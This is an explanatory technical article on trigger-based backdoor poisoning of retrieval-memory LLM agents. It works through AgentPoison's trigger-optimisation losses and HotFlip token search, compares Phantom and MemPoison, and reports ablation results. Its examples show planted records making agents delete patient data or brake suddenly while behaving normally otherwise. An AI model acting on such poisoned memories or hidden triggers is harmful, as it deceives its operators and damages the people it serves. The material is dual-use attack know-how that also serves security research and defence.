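# Trigger-based poisoning of LLM agents with retrieval memory, and its dependence on the embedding model

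## How an agent with retrieval memory works, and what a trigger does to it

An AI agent is a language model that plans actions, such as querying a database or steering a simulated car, and carries them out through tools. Many agents have a retrieval memory, which is a store of past cases or documents. Before acting, the agent fetches the items most similar to the current request. This memory lets the agent improve without retraining, but it also gives anyone who can write to it some influence over what the agent does.

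Trigger-based memory poisoning exploits that influence. An attacker plants a few records in the agent's memory and ties them to a trigger word or phrase. When a request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the planted records, follows them as examples of good practice, and takes an action the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise, the agent does not use the planted records and works as before.

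The attack depends on how the agent measures similarity between texts, and many agents use an embedding model for this. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Different embedding models give the same sentence different vectors, so a trigger built for one model may not work on another.

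### From request to action

*EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for hospital records. A clinician asks a question in plain language, and the agent writes code that looks up the answer in the hospital's tables. The model does this better with worked examples in its prompt, but the prompt has room for only a few. The agent therefore keeps a long-term memory of code that worked, and for each new question it replaces the prompt's default examples with the most relevant cases from memory. Each memory record has a key, which is the text the agent compares with the request (here an earlier question), and a value, which is the stored solution (here the code).

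Other agents use different keys and values. In *DiLu* (2023), a driving agent, the key is a description of a traffic scene and the value is the reasoning that led to a good decision in it. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) describes storing whole trajectories, the full sequence of observations and actions from an earlier task, and pasting the closest ones into the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Retrieved examples can improve an agent's performance substantially. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Ferraz and colleagues list a success rate of 29.9% for a small open model without examples and 83.6% for the same model with retrieved trajectories, though they caution that the comparison is rough because the set-ups may differ. A model that relies this much on retrieved examples may also follow bad ones.

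The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a request $q$, a key $k$ and an embedding model $E$,

$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products; the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The agent computes this figure for every key and keeps the $K$ records with the highest values, which is top-K retrieval. It then places those records in the prompt as worked examples. In the notation of Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who devised the attack on agents known as AgentPoison, the model outputs an action $a=\mathrm{LLM}(q,\mathcal{E}_K(q,\mathcal{D}))$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the memory and $\mathcal{E}_K$ the set of fetched records,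 and the agent executes the action by calling a tool. (Their text asks for the keys with the "minimum" similarity, evidently a slip for the maximum; *RAG-Modulo* (2024) has the same step with the maximum.)

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, $K=2$, and a clinician asks how many patients received aspirin in March. The embedding model maps this request to (4, 3). The memory holds four records, two legitimate and two planted, and the planted records' keys contain the trigger. Adding the trigger to the request changes its vector to (−5, 12).

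| Key (invented) | Vector | Similarity to the plain request | Similarity to the request with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many patients received aspirin last year? | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 2. How many patients received ibuprofen in May? | (5, 12) | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 3. What does a blood test cost? + trigger | (−3, 4) | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 4. When was this patient admitted? + trigger | (−4, 3) | −0.28 | 0.86 |

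The plain request fetches records 1 and 2, whose values contain code for counting patients, and the model writes similar code. The request with the trigger fetches records 3 and 4. If both values contain a command to delete data, the model has two examples in which a request with this odd phrase leads to a deletion, and none in which it leads to a count. Only the request differs between the two cases, since the memory, embedding model and language model are the same. The example assumes that the phrase moves the request's vector far enough to change which records are fetched. A phrase picked at random will often move it much less, and finding one that works is the attacker's main technical problem.

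Not every agent searches its memory by embedding alone. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), the agent decides for each question whether to search by embedding, by keyword or by both. The version of EHRAgent that Shi and colleagues published has no embedding model. It ranks past questions by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Chen and colleagues, who attacked EHRAgent and two other agents, gave it embedding-based retrieval, which opened it to embedding attacks. They also enlarged its memory from four starting cases to 700, because nearly every attack they tried succeeded against such a small memory. Their results for EHRAgent therefore describe a modified version with a larger memory that is harder to attack.

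### How embedding models learn what is similar

The embedding model learns from data which texts should lie close together. Chen and colleagues sort the models they attack into two groups by training method.

The contrastive group includes DPR, ANCE and BGE. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained DPR on questions, each with one passage that answers it, $p^+$, and several that do not, $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$. Training minimises the loss

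$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}},$$

which is small when the question is much more similar to the right passage than to the wrong ones. Each training step thus pulls matching texts together and pushes the others apart. For wrong passages, Karpukhin and colleagues mostly reused the right answers to other questions in the same batch, which costs almost nothing.

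The contrastive models differ most in how their wrong passages are chosen. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, argued that passages from the same batch are usually too easy to reject to teach the model much. For ANCE, they searched the whole collection with the partly trained model and used the wrong passages it ranked highest. BGE relies more on quantity. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *C-Pack*, first pre-trained the model on plain text, then ran contrastive training on text pairs in batches of up to 19,200, and finished with a smaller labelled set that included one wrong passage per pair, chosen to be hard to reject. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 19,200 in the middle stage raised the retrieval score on their Chinese benchmark from 57.25 to 63.90.

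REALM and ORQA make up the other group, in which the embedding model trains together with a language model that uses what it fetches. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, hid words in a sentence, let the system fetch documents, and had it predict the hidden words. With $x$ for the sentence, $y$ for the hidden words and $z$ for a document, the probability of a correct prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x).$$

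No one labels the right document. Instead, training raises a document's score for that sentence if the document makes the hidden words more likely than the fetched documents do on average, and lowers it if the document makes them less likely. The embedding model therefore learns which texts help with a prediction, unlike DPR, which learns which texts people have paired. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) describes similar training for ORQA on questions and their answers, with a second model that marks the answer within the fetched passage.

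The two groups overlap in how they are trained. Both REALM and ORQA begin with a warm-up called the Inverse Cloze Task, in which the model sees a sentence and must pick out the passage it came from. ORQA's model picks from the passages in the batch, so this warm-up is itself contrastive training. Lee and colleagues then froze ORQA's passage encoder, so its passage vectors come entirely from the contrastive stage. REALM's partner model fills in blanks and ORQA's marks spans, whereas the model that drives an agent generates text. Any difference in how triggers behave between the two groups has to be interpreted with this overlap in mind.

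Whether the agent uses one encoder or two matters at least as much to an attacker. DPR has two, one for questions and one for passages, because a question and the passage that answers it are different kinds of text. An agent usually compares a request with earlier requests, and Chen and colleagues describe a single encoder for both as typical. *RAG-Modulo* has this design, as do *MINDSTORES* (2025), which embeds an agent's past states, tasks, plans and outcomes, and the image-captioning agent in *From Simple to Professional* (2024), which uses a BGE model. A phrase that appears in both the request and a planted key tends to move both vectors in the same direction when the same encoder produces them. With two encoders, the attacker would need a phrase that moves the outputs of two different functions to the same place.

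Some systems, such as DPR, rank by the dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. The two measures are equal when the vectors have length 1. Otherwise, the dot product favors longer vectors. In the invented example, it would rank record 2 above record 1 for the plain request, by 56 to 24.

### What makes the attack a backdoor

A backdoor makes a machine-learning system produce an output chosen by the attacker when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, that output is a target action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent or the deletion of a patient's data for a records agent. The normal behavior keeps the attack hidden, since an operator who tests the agent on ordinary requests finds nothing wrong.

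That second goal separates a backdoor from poisoning that lowers quality on all requests. Filling a memory with misleading records also does harm, but users will notice that the agent has got worse. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on their driving agent. In one configuration, it chose the correct action for 91.6% of trigger-free requests with a clean memory, 91.1% after their own attack, and 86.8% after an older poisoning method. The older method was designed for search systems and does not try to preserve normal behaviour.

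The classic backdoor sits in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign classifier that recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor could survive retraining for another task, with the trigger still reducing accuracy on the new task by 25% on average. Yang, Bi and colleagues, in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, applied the idea to agents by poisoning the examples used to train the agent's language model. Such an attacker has to supply training data or the trained model itself. Memory poisoning changes no weights and needs only write access to the memory store, at any time after the agent goes into service. A defender can remove the attack by deleting the planted records, whereas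 a backdoor in the weights has no single entry to delete.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026) groups these attacks together and classifies them by whether they enter through an agent's planning, memory or tools. It also tracks the trigger through the later steps of a task. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 77.97% of memory attacks, compared with 60.28% of tool attacks and 43.58% of planning attacks.

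This attack is closer to ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model will read, such as a web page, and hopes the model obeys it. Here, the trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction. It can be a meaningless or harmless phrase that only changes which records the agent fetches, and those records can look like ordinary solved cases. A filter that looks for commands in incoming requests would miss such a trigger. An attacker could also combine the two methods by writing an instruction into a planted record, but the model would see it only when the agent retrieved that record.

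### From search systems to agents

The method grew out of attacks on search. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced corpus poisoning, which means planting texts in a searchable collection so that the system retrieves them for chosen queries. Earlier attacks had edited a passage to raise its rank for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues wanted a passage that would be retrieved for many queries, including ones the attacker had never seen. They took a passage from the collection and replaced its tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, using the embedding model's gradients to choose replacements that would raise the passage's average similarity to a set of training queries.

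Contriever, a contrastive model trained without labelled pairs, ranked a single 50-token adversarial passage in its top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen questions in the Natural Questions test set. Models trained on labelled pairs were more resistant. The same attack on a DPR model had no success with one passage and succeeded on 18.8% of questions with 50 passages. The attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every model that Zhong and colleagues tested with 500 passages, which is still less than 0.02% of the collection.

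That work uses no trigger. The planted passage has to lie close to as many ordinary queries as possible, so it disturbs ordinary use by design. In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues instead look for a phrase that moves any request containing it away from ordinary requests and into a region of the embedding space where only the planted keys lie. The 2026 survey *LLM agents security duality* lists AgentPoison as the first backdoor attack aimed specifically at agents with retrieval, followed by MINJA, a 2025 attack that poisons the memory using only ordinary queries.

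Zhong and colleagues saw a practical strength in corpus poisoning because the attacker doesn't need to alter anyone's query. A backdoor lacks this advantage, since somebody has to put the trigger into the request.

### Who puts the trigger into the request

Chen and colleagues specify what the attacker can do to the memory and what the attacker knows about the embedding model, but not who supplies the trigger. How dangerous the attack is in practice depends a good deal on who supplies it. In their experiments, they add the trigger to the test requests themselves.

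The simplest candidate is the attacker, acting as a user. This is plausible where many people share one agent and one memory. The attacker gains little, however, unless the agent has permissions that its users lack or would refuse a direct request for the same action, such as deleting a record.

The phrase can also arrive in text that somebody else wrote, since users paste emails and documents into their requests, and agents read web pages and product listings as they work. Yang and colleagues built a weight backdoor for a shopping agent that was triggered by a brand name in the search results. The agent then bought that brand without weighing the alternatives. For a memory attack, text that turns up halfway through a task matters only if the agent searches its memory again afterwards. Ferraz and colleagues test a static design, in which the agent retrieves once at the start, so a trigger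 in a later web page comes too late. They also test a dynamic design, in which the agent repeats the search as the task goes on and includes the recent history in the query. *RAG-Modulo* also retrieves at every decision. In a driving agent such as *DiLu*, the request is a description of the current traffic scene, so an outsider would have to get the phrase into that description.

Finally, an innocent user may set off the attack with a common word. Yang and colleagues show this with "sneakers" in a shopping request, and they consider it a particular danger of agent backdoors. Their backdoor is in the model's weights, however, where training can attach a behaviour to almost any word. A common word works less well as a trigger for a memory backdoor because it also occurs in the keys of legitimate records, which then compete with the planted ones for retrieval. It also probably does little to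 move a request's embedding away from its neighbours. A more distinctive phrase should fetch the planted records more reliably, but users are less likely to type it by accident.

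## How a trigger is made to fetch the poisoned records

In the invented hospital example, adding one phrase moved a request away from the legitimate records and close to the planted ones. In *AGENTPOISON*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues use optimisation to search for such a phrase. The trigger should move any request that contains it into a small region of the embedding space that holds no legitimate keys. It can appear anywhere in the request. Each planted key is an ordinary request with the same trigger added, so an agent that uses a single encoder for requests and keys places it in that region too. The attacker doesn't have to optimise the keys separately.

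The region should be far from the legitimate keys, and the triggered requests should lie close together inside it. Suppose that all triggered requests and planted keys lie within a distance $r$ of a central point, and that the nearest legitimate key is at a distance $D$ from that point. Each triggered request is then at most $2r$ from every planted key and at least $D-r$ from every legitimate key. If $D>3r$, every triggered request is closer to all the planted keys than to any legitimate one. For vectors of length 1, ranking by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking by distance, because $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$, so the planted keys also rank above the legitimate ones by cosine similarity.

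The attacker can meet this condition by moving the cluster further out or making it tighter. The condition doesn't depend on the number of legitimate records, so a handful of planted records can be enough in a memory of thousands. If the agent fetches $K$ records, $K$ planted ones fill all the results.

### The optimisation problem and its four losses

The attacker's main goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_q}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(q\oplus x_t,\ \mathcal{E}_K(q\oplus x_t,\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}}(x_t)))=a_m\big)\big].$$

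Here $q$ is a request drawn from the distribution of ordinary requests $\pi_q$, $x_t$ is the trigger, $\oplus$ stands for inserting it, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}}(x_t)$ is the memory including the planted records, and $a_m$ is the target action. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the share of triggered requests that lead to the target action. A matching expression gives the share of requests without the trigger that still lead to the correct action, which the attacker also wants to be high.

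Neither expression is easy to optimise directly. The trigger affects both which records the agent fetches and what the language model does with them, and most small changes to the trigger leave the outcome exactly as it was, so they give the search no direction. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the two goals with a problem whose main part varies smoothly with the request's vector:

$$\min_{x_t}\ \mathcal{L}_{uni}(x_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{tar}(x_t)\le\eta_{tar},\quad \mathcal{L}_{coh}(x_t)\le\eta_{coh}.$$

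The uniqueness loss $\mathcal{L}_{uni}$ and the compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_{cpt}$ describe the region, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of compactness. The target-action loss $\mathcal{L}_{tar}$ and the coherence loss $\mathcal{L}_{coh}$ only have to stay below the limits $\eta_{tar}$ and $\eta_{coh}$. The attacker computes all four losses on a sample of $M$ ordinary requests, $q_1,\dots,q_M$. In the formulas below, $z_j$ is the vector of $q_j$ with the trigger added.

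For the uniqueness loss, the attacker first groups the vectors of the legitimate keys into $N$ clusters and takes their centres $c_1,\dots,c_N$. The loss is the average distance between triggered requests and these centres, with a minus sign so that a greater distance means a lower loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{uni}=-\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert z_j-c_n\rVert .$$

The compactness loss is the average distance between the triggered requests and their own mean vector $\bar z$:

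$$\mathcal{L}_{cpt}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert .$$

In a two-dimensional example, the single legitimate centre is at (1, 0) and two requests are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A candidate trigger moves the requests to (0, 1) and (0.28, 0.96).

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the centre | 0 and 0.63 | 1.41 and 1.20 |
| Uniqueness loss | −0.32 | −1.31 |
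| Mean of the two requests | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.14, 0.98) |
| Distance of each request to the mean | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Compactness loss | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Both losses fall, so the search would accept this trigger. With $\lambda=1$, their sum drops from 0 to about −1.17. The attacker then plants a key made from the first request and the trigger, at (0, 1). The second request with the trigger has a similarity of 0.96 to this key and 0.28 to the legitimate centre, so it fetches the planted record. Without the trigger, the same request has a similarity of 0.6 to the planted key and 0.8 to the centre, so a legitimate record at the centre would still be retrieved, though by a smaller margin than for the first request.

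The uniqueness loss can favour an occupied region over an empty one because it averages the distance to all centres. Suppose three centres are at (1, 0) and one is at (−1, 0). A trigger that moves every request to (−1, 0), the middle of a legitimate cluster, has a loss of −1.5. A trigger that moves them to (0, 1), which is empty, has a worse loss of −1.41. The loss also uses straight-line distance, while the agent ranks records by angle. If the embedding model's vectors vary in length, a trigger could lower the loss by making vectors longer without turning them away from the legitimate keys.

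*MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) applies the same idea with different formulas to attack agents that summarise conversations before storing them. Its trigger search combines a loss for a tight cluster, based on squared distances to the mean, with a loss for separation from legitimate texts. The separation loss uses a margin, which usually means that distance counts only up to a set limit. The trigger must also survive the summarising.

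The target-action loss concerns what happens after retrieval:

$$\mathcal{L}_{tar}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}P\big(a_m\mid q_j\oplus x_t,\ R_j\big),$$

where $R_j$ is the set of records that the agent fetches for the triggered request. This is the average probability that the language model outputs the target action, with a minus sign. Chen and colleagues list a limit of 0.8 for it. Taken literally, that limit would exclude nothing, since the loss is never above zero; they presumably mean an average probability of at least 0.8.

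Some language models return text without probabilities. For these, Chen and colleagues estimate the loss by counting how often the target action appears in repeated runs. They prove that an error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, requires no more than about

$$N=\frac{64}{\epsilon^2}\Big(2d\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\Big)$$

samples, where $d$ measures how many different yes-or-no patterns the model's behaviour can produce across requests. They call this efficient because $N$ grows only polynomially as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The guarantee is still expensive. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and with $d$ at its minimum of 1, the formula gives about 89,000 samples. An attacker would in practice use far fewer and do without the guarantee.

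The coherence loss measures how natural the triggered request looks to a small language model, in this case GPT-2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{coh}(x_t)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_{\mathrm{LLM}_b}\big(q^{(i)}\mid q^{(<i)}\big).$$

The triggered request has $T$ tokens, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}_b}(q^{(i)}\mid q^{(<i)})$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to token $i$ given the preceding tokens. The exponential of this loss is the perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is. The constraint applies to the whole request, so the trigger has to read smoothly and fit the surrounding sentences.

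### Searching among tokens

A trigger consists of tokens, so the attacker cannot lower the loss by repeatedly making small adjustments in the direction given by the gradient, as they could with a list of numbers. There is no text halfway between "river" and "invoice". Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. Many embedding models build on BERT, a language model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. That vocabulary allows about $7\times10^{26}$ six-token triggers, each with some 180,000 variants that differ from it in one token.

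Chen and colleagues use a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed for fooling text classifiers. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each character of a text as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, all zeros except for a 1 at the character actually used. The classifier's loss $J$ has a derivative for every entry, including the entries for characters that do not occur in the text. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at some position changes the loss by approximately

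$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}} .$$

One run of the model and one gradient computation therefore give an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the model once for each replacement.

The same idea works for whole tokens. An embedding model first turns each token $t$ into an input vector $e_t$, then computes the vector for the full text from these input vectors. The estimated change in the loss from replacing $t$ with $t'$ is $(e_{t'}-e_t)^{\top}\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L}$. Since $e_t$ is the same for all candidates, the attacker can rank the vocabulary by $e_{t'}^{\top}\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L}$ alone. For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token is at (1, 1), candidates at (−1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0) have estimated changes of −4, −3 and +3, so the first looks best.

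These figures are estimates because they assume that the loss changes linearly between tokens. That is accurate for small steps, but swapping a token is a large step. The usual remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist tokens, then compute the true loss for each one. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) describes this procedure for the passages of Zhong and colleagues. Each step shortlists 100 tokens for one random position, tests them all, and makes the best replacement only if it raises the passage's average similarity to the queries. A 50-token passage takes up to 5,000 steps.

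The original code took about four hours for one passage, and Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes, partly by replacing a batch of queries with its mean vector. With dot products this gives the same result, because the average of a passage's similarities to many queries equals its similarity to their mean. The attacker can compute that mean once and reuse it. The attacker can't do this with AgentPoison's trigger because the trigger is part of every request, so each new token changes all the request vectors and they have to be computed again.

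The search by Chen and colleagues starts from a phrase that a language model wrote to suit the agent's task. Each round picks a random position in the trigger and uses the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{uni}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{cpt}$ to find the 500 most promising replacement tokens. The algorithm samples 100 of these, favoring tokens that read naturally in context, and applies the target-action constraint to them. Almost no candidate meets the limit early in the search, so a candidate also passes if its target-action loss is no higher than in the previous round. Of the candidates that pass, the algorithm keeps those that most improve the main objective. Narrowing the candidates first reduces computation because the agent's language model, which takes the most compute to run, evaluates only 100 candidates per round instead of the whole vocabulary. In plots of the driving agent's embedding space,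 the triggered requests form a separate cluster within about 15 rounds.

Chen and colleagues call their method a beam search, which carries several candidate solutions forward so that one that looks second-best now can still win later. However, the settings they list include a beam size of 1, which makes their search greedy, meaning it keeps only one candidate. A wider beam might find better triggers, though it would take more computation. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier, a beam of ten candidates fooled it on more than 90% of texts, even counting only errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9, and a greedy search did less well.

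The result of such a search can also depend on where it starts. When Li and colleagues ran their faster method with five random seeds, a single passage aimed at Contriever reached the top 20 for 73.1% of test questions on average, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points. The slower original method had a standard deviation of only 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so their tables don't show how much a trigger's success varies with the starting point.

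A trigger has more freedom than the edits HotFlip was built for. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads whole words, they allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Within those limits, they found one- or two-word edits that fooled the classifier for only 41 texts, 2% of those it had classified correctly. An AgentPoison trigger is added text, so it has no original meaning to preserve and only has to read well enough to meet the coherence limit.

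### What each loss contributes

Chen and colleagues tested the losses by removing one at a time. They used three agents: the driving agent, a question-answering agent that searches Wikipedia passages, and the modified EHRAgent for hospital records. All three ran on GPT-3.5 with a contrastive embedding model. Retrieval success here is the share of triggered requests for which every fetched record is poisoned. This is stricter than the retrieval goal behind the losses, which requires only one poisoned record among the $K$ fetched. Chen and colleagues justify the stricter measure by noting that some agents filter what they fetch. The driving agent, for example, has a language model pick the most relevant experience, which could be a legitimate one if any were fetched. Accuracy is the share of correct actions on requests without the trigger.

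| Losses used (all figures in %) | Driving: retrieval success | Driving: accuracy | Questions: retrieval success | Questions: accuracy | Records: retrieval success | Records: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 80.0 | 91.1 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 98.9 | 72.9 |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4 | 87.8 | 25.5 | 57.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Without compactness | 63.0 | 90.1 | 38.6 | 62.8 | 82.0 | 72.5 |
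| Without target action | 81.3 | 91.3 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Without coherence | 83.5 | 91.5 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 95.4 | 77.0 |

Retrieval success depends mostly on the two losses that shape the region, uniqueness and compactness. On the driving agent, it falls from 80.0% to 57.4% without uniqueness and to 63.0% without compactness. On the question-answering agent, both drops are larger, and removing uniqueness again causes the larger one. The driving agent's test set has 250 scenes, so a figure of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The driving agent's two drops are well outside that margin, but its small gains from removing the target-action or coherence loss could be due to chance.

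In Chen and colleagues' results, accuracy on ordinary requests drops further without uniqueness than without compactness on all three agents, and on the records agent it barely changes without compactness. This contradicts their statement that accuracy on these requests is more sensitive to compactness. It fits the geometry, since ordinary requests will retrieve planted keys that stay near the legitimate ones.

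The evidence that the target-action loss helps is weaker. On the driving agent, 68.5% of successful retrievals led to the target action with this loss and 61.8% without it, so it seems to help a little. But on the records agent, end-to-end success rose from 58.3% to 83.6% when the researchers removed it. They do not explain this increase, and with about 100 test requests, it is too large to attribute to sampling alone. The coherence loss lowers the perplexity of triggered requests, as intended, from 36.6 to 14.8 on the driving agent and from 955.4 to 505.0 on the records agent, but only from 81.8 to 76.6 on the question-answering agent.

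The main experiments used 20 planted records and a six-token trigger for the driving agent, four records and five tokens for the question-answering agent, and two records and two tokens for the records agent. Chen and colleagues describe the planted records as less than 0.1% of each memory. That is true for the driving and question-answering agents, whose memories hold about 23,000 and 10,000 entries, but the records agent's two planted records among 700 are nearly 0.3%.

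The researchers also tested the attack with fewer planted records and shorter triggers. Average retrieval success was 62.0% with one planted record and 79.0% with a one-token trigger. These were separate tests, although the paper's introduction describes high success with one record and a one-token trigger together. The single record was tested with a four-token trigger, and the one-token trigger with 32 records. One planted record can fill all $K$ places, as the strict count requires, only if $K$ is 1, so in the test that gave 62.0%, either the agent fetched a single record or the researchers counted success more loosely. In a comparison of triggers with two, five and eight tokens on the question-answering agent, longer triggers generally did better.

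### Fixing the trigger and optimising the stored text

An AgentPoison trigger is the phrase its search produces, and users are unlikely to type it by chance. In *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), the attacker instead picks an ordinary word or name that users will type anyway, such as a brand, and optimises the text that goes into the store. *Phantom* mainly targets systems that answer questions from a document collection, where the attacker plants a single passage. One part of the passage makes the system retrieve it, and the rest contains instructions for the language model.

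Simply repeating the trigger word in the passage doesn't work. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this with three names, and the passage never reached the top five results for questions containing the name. They conclude that a well-trained embedding model responds to the overall meaning of a text more than to the presence of one word. So they take a set of questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ without the trigger $s$, add the trigger to each, and search for a passage $p$ that minimises

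$$L_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{sim}(p,q_j)-\mathrm{sim}(p,q_j\oplus s)\big].$$

The loss is low when the passage is similar to the questions with the trigger and dissimilar to the same questions without it. The search again uses HotFlip, starting from blank tokens and working through the positions in order. The attack needs a fairly long optimised text. For one trigger on Contriever, the passage missed the top five for 82.3% of triggered questions when the attacker optimised 32 tokens, 56% with 64 tokens, 4% with 128 and 0% with 256. Phantom's passage should look much stranger to anyone who reads the store than a planted key in AgentPoison, which is an ordinary request plus a few tokens.

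The main tests on Contriever used six everyday names as triggers, in real search questions where the name occurred naturally. The passage missed the top five for between 0.0% and 10.7% of questions. A common word can therefore work as a trigger if the attacker optimises the stored text to match it. The failure rate varied a good deal with the embedding model. When Chaudhari and colleagues optimised passages directly against DPR, using 256 tokens, the passages missed the top five for 29.3% to 62% of questions, depending on the name. On a version of Contriever trained further on labelled pairs, the failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 48%.

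These differences between names reflect a limit on what the attacker can do. Since the trigger is fixed, so is the distance by which it moves a question's vector. Chaudhari and colleagues call a trigger viable if some vector $v$ exists for which

$$E(q_t)\cdot v>s(q_t)\quad\text{and}\quad E(q_c)\cdot v<s(q_c)$$

for all questions $q_t$ with the trigger and all questions $q_c$ without it. Here $s(q)$ is the similarity of the last document that makes it into the results for question $q$, so a passage at $v$ would be in the results for every triggered question and for no other. If this threshold were the same for all questions, the condition would mean that a flat boundary separates the two groups of vectors.

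Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea on 198 words from a large set of search questions. For each word, they took 50 questions that contained it and 50 that didn't. A flat boundary separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word, so separability didn't distinguish good triggers from bad ones. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 points, however they are labelled. The researchers therefore measured the distance between the two groups' mean vectors. They then ran the attack for every word and counted a word as viable if the attack succeeded more than once. Roughly half the words were viable. The distance predicted viability reasonably well, especially when it was very small or very large.

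The loss itself explains why this distance is informative. If similarity is the dot product, and $m_s$ and $m_0$ are the mean vectors of the questions with and without the trigger, then

$$L_{\text{ret}}=-E(p)\cdot(m_s-m_0).$$

For a passage vector of length 1, the average similarity to triggered questions can exceed the average similarity to questions without the trigger by at most the length of $m_s-m_0$. In the two-number example above, the trigger moves the mean from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.14, 0.98), a distance of 1.02, so the limit is high. If a trigger moved the mean by only 0.1, the difference could be at most 0.1 whatever passage the attacker used, and the passage would tend to be retrieved for both kinds of question or for neither. AgentPoison avoids such a low limit by choosing a trigger with a low uniqueness loss, which generally means a larger shift.

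Even a large shift doesn't guarantee success in Phantom, because the definition requires only that a suitable vector exist. The attacker must also find a text that the embedding model places close to that vector.

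## How the fetched records lead to the chosen action

Poisoned records cause harm only if the agent's language model acts on them. The attacker relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If every example containing a certain phrase ends in an emergency stop, the model may infer that the phrase calls for one.

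The model can also disregard the examples, since its instructions, its training and the details of the request usually point to a different action. The driving agent that Chen and colleagues attacked with AgentPoison also keeps legitimate default examples in its prompt and adds the fetched records to them. Fetching poisoned records therefore doesn't guarantee the attacker's chosen action. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, separately measures the share of later tasks for which an agent fetches poisoned content and the share on which it does what the attacker wanted.

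### Two kinds of poisoned record

The simpler kind of poisoned record is a genuine case with an altered action. The attacker adds the trigger to the key and replaces the stored solution with the target action, so an ordinary question about a patient appears to have led to a deletion. Chen and colleagues call this an adversarial backdoor. They concede that it is easy to detect, because anyone who compares the stored solution with the request will see that they don't match.

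The other kind keeps the genuine action. The attacker looks for cases in which the target action was already correct and adds only the trigger. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car standing still near a bicycle, where the correct plan is to stop. When the agent later meets a different scene, with the car moving and a motorcycle in front, the trigger in the request causes the bicycle record to be retrieved, and the model again plans to stop. They call this a spurious correlation because the trigger and the action occur together but neither is a reason for the other.

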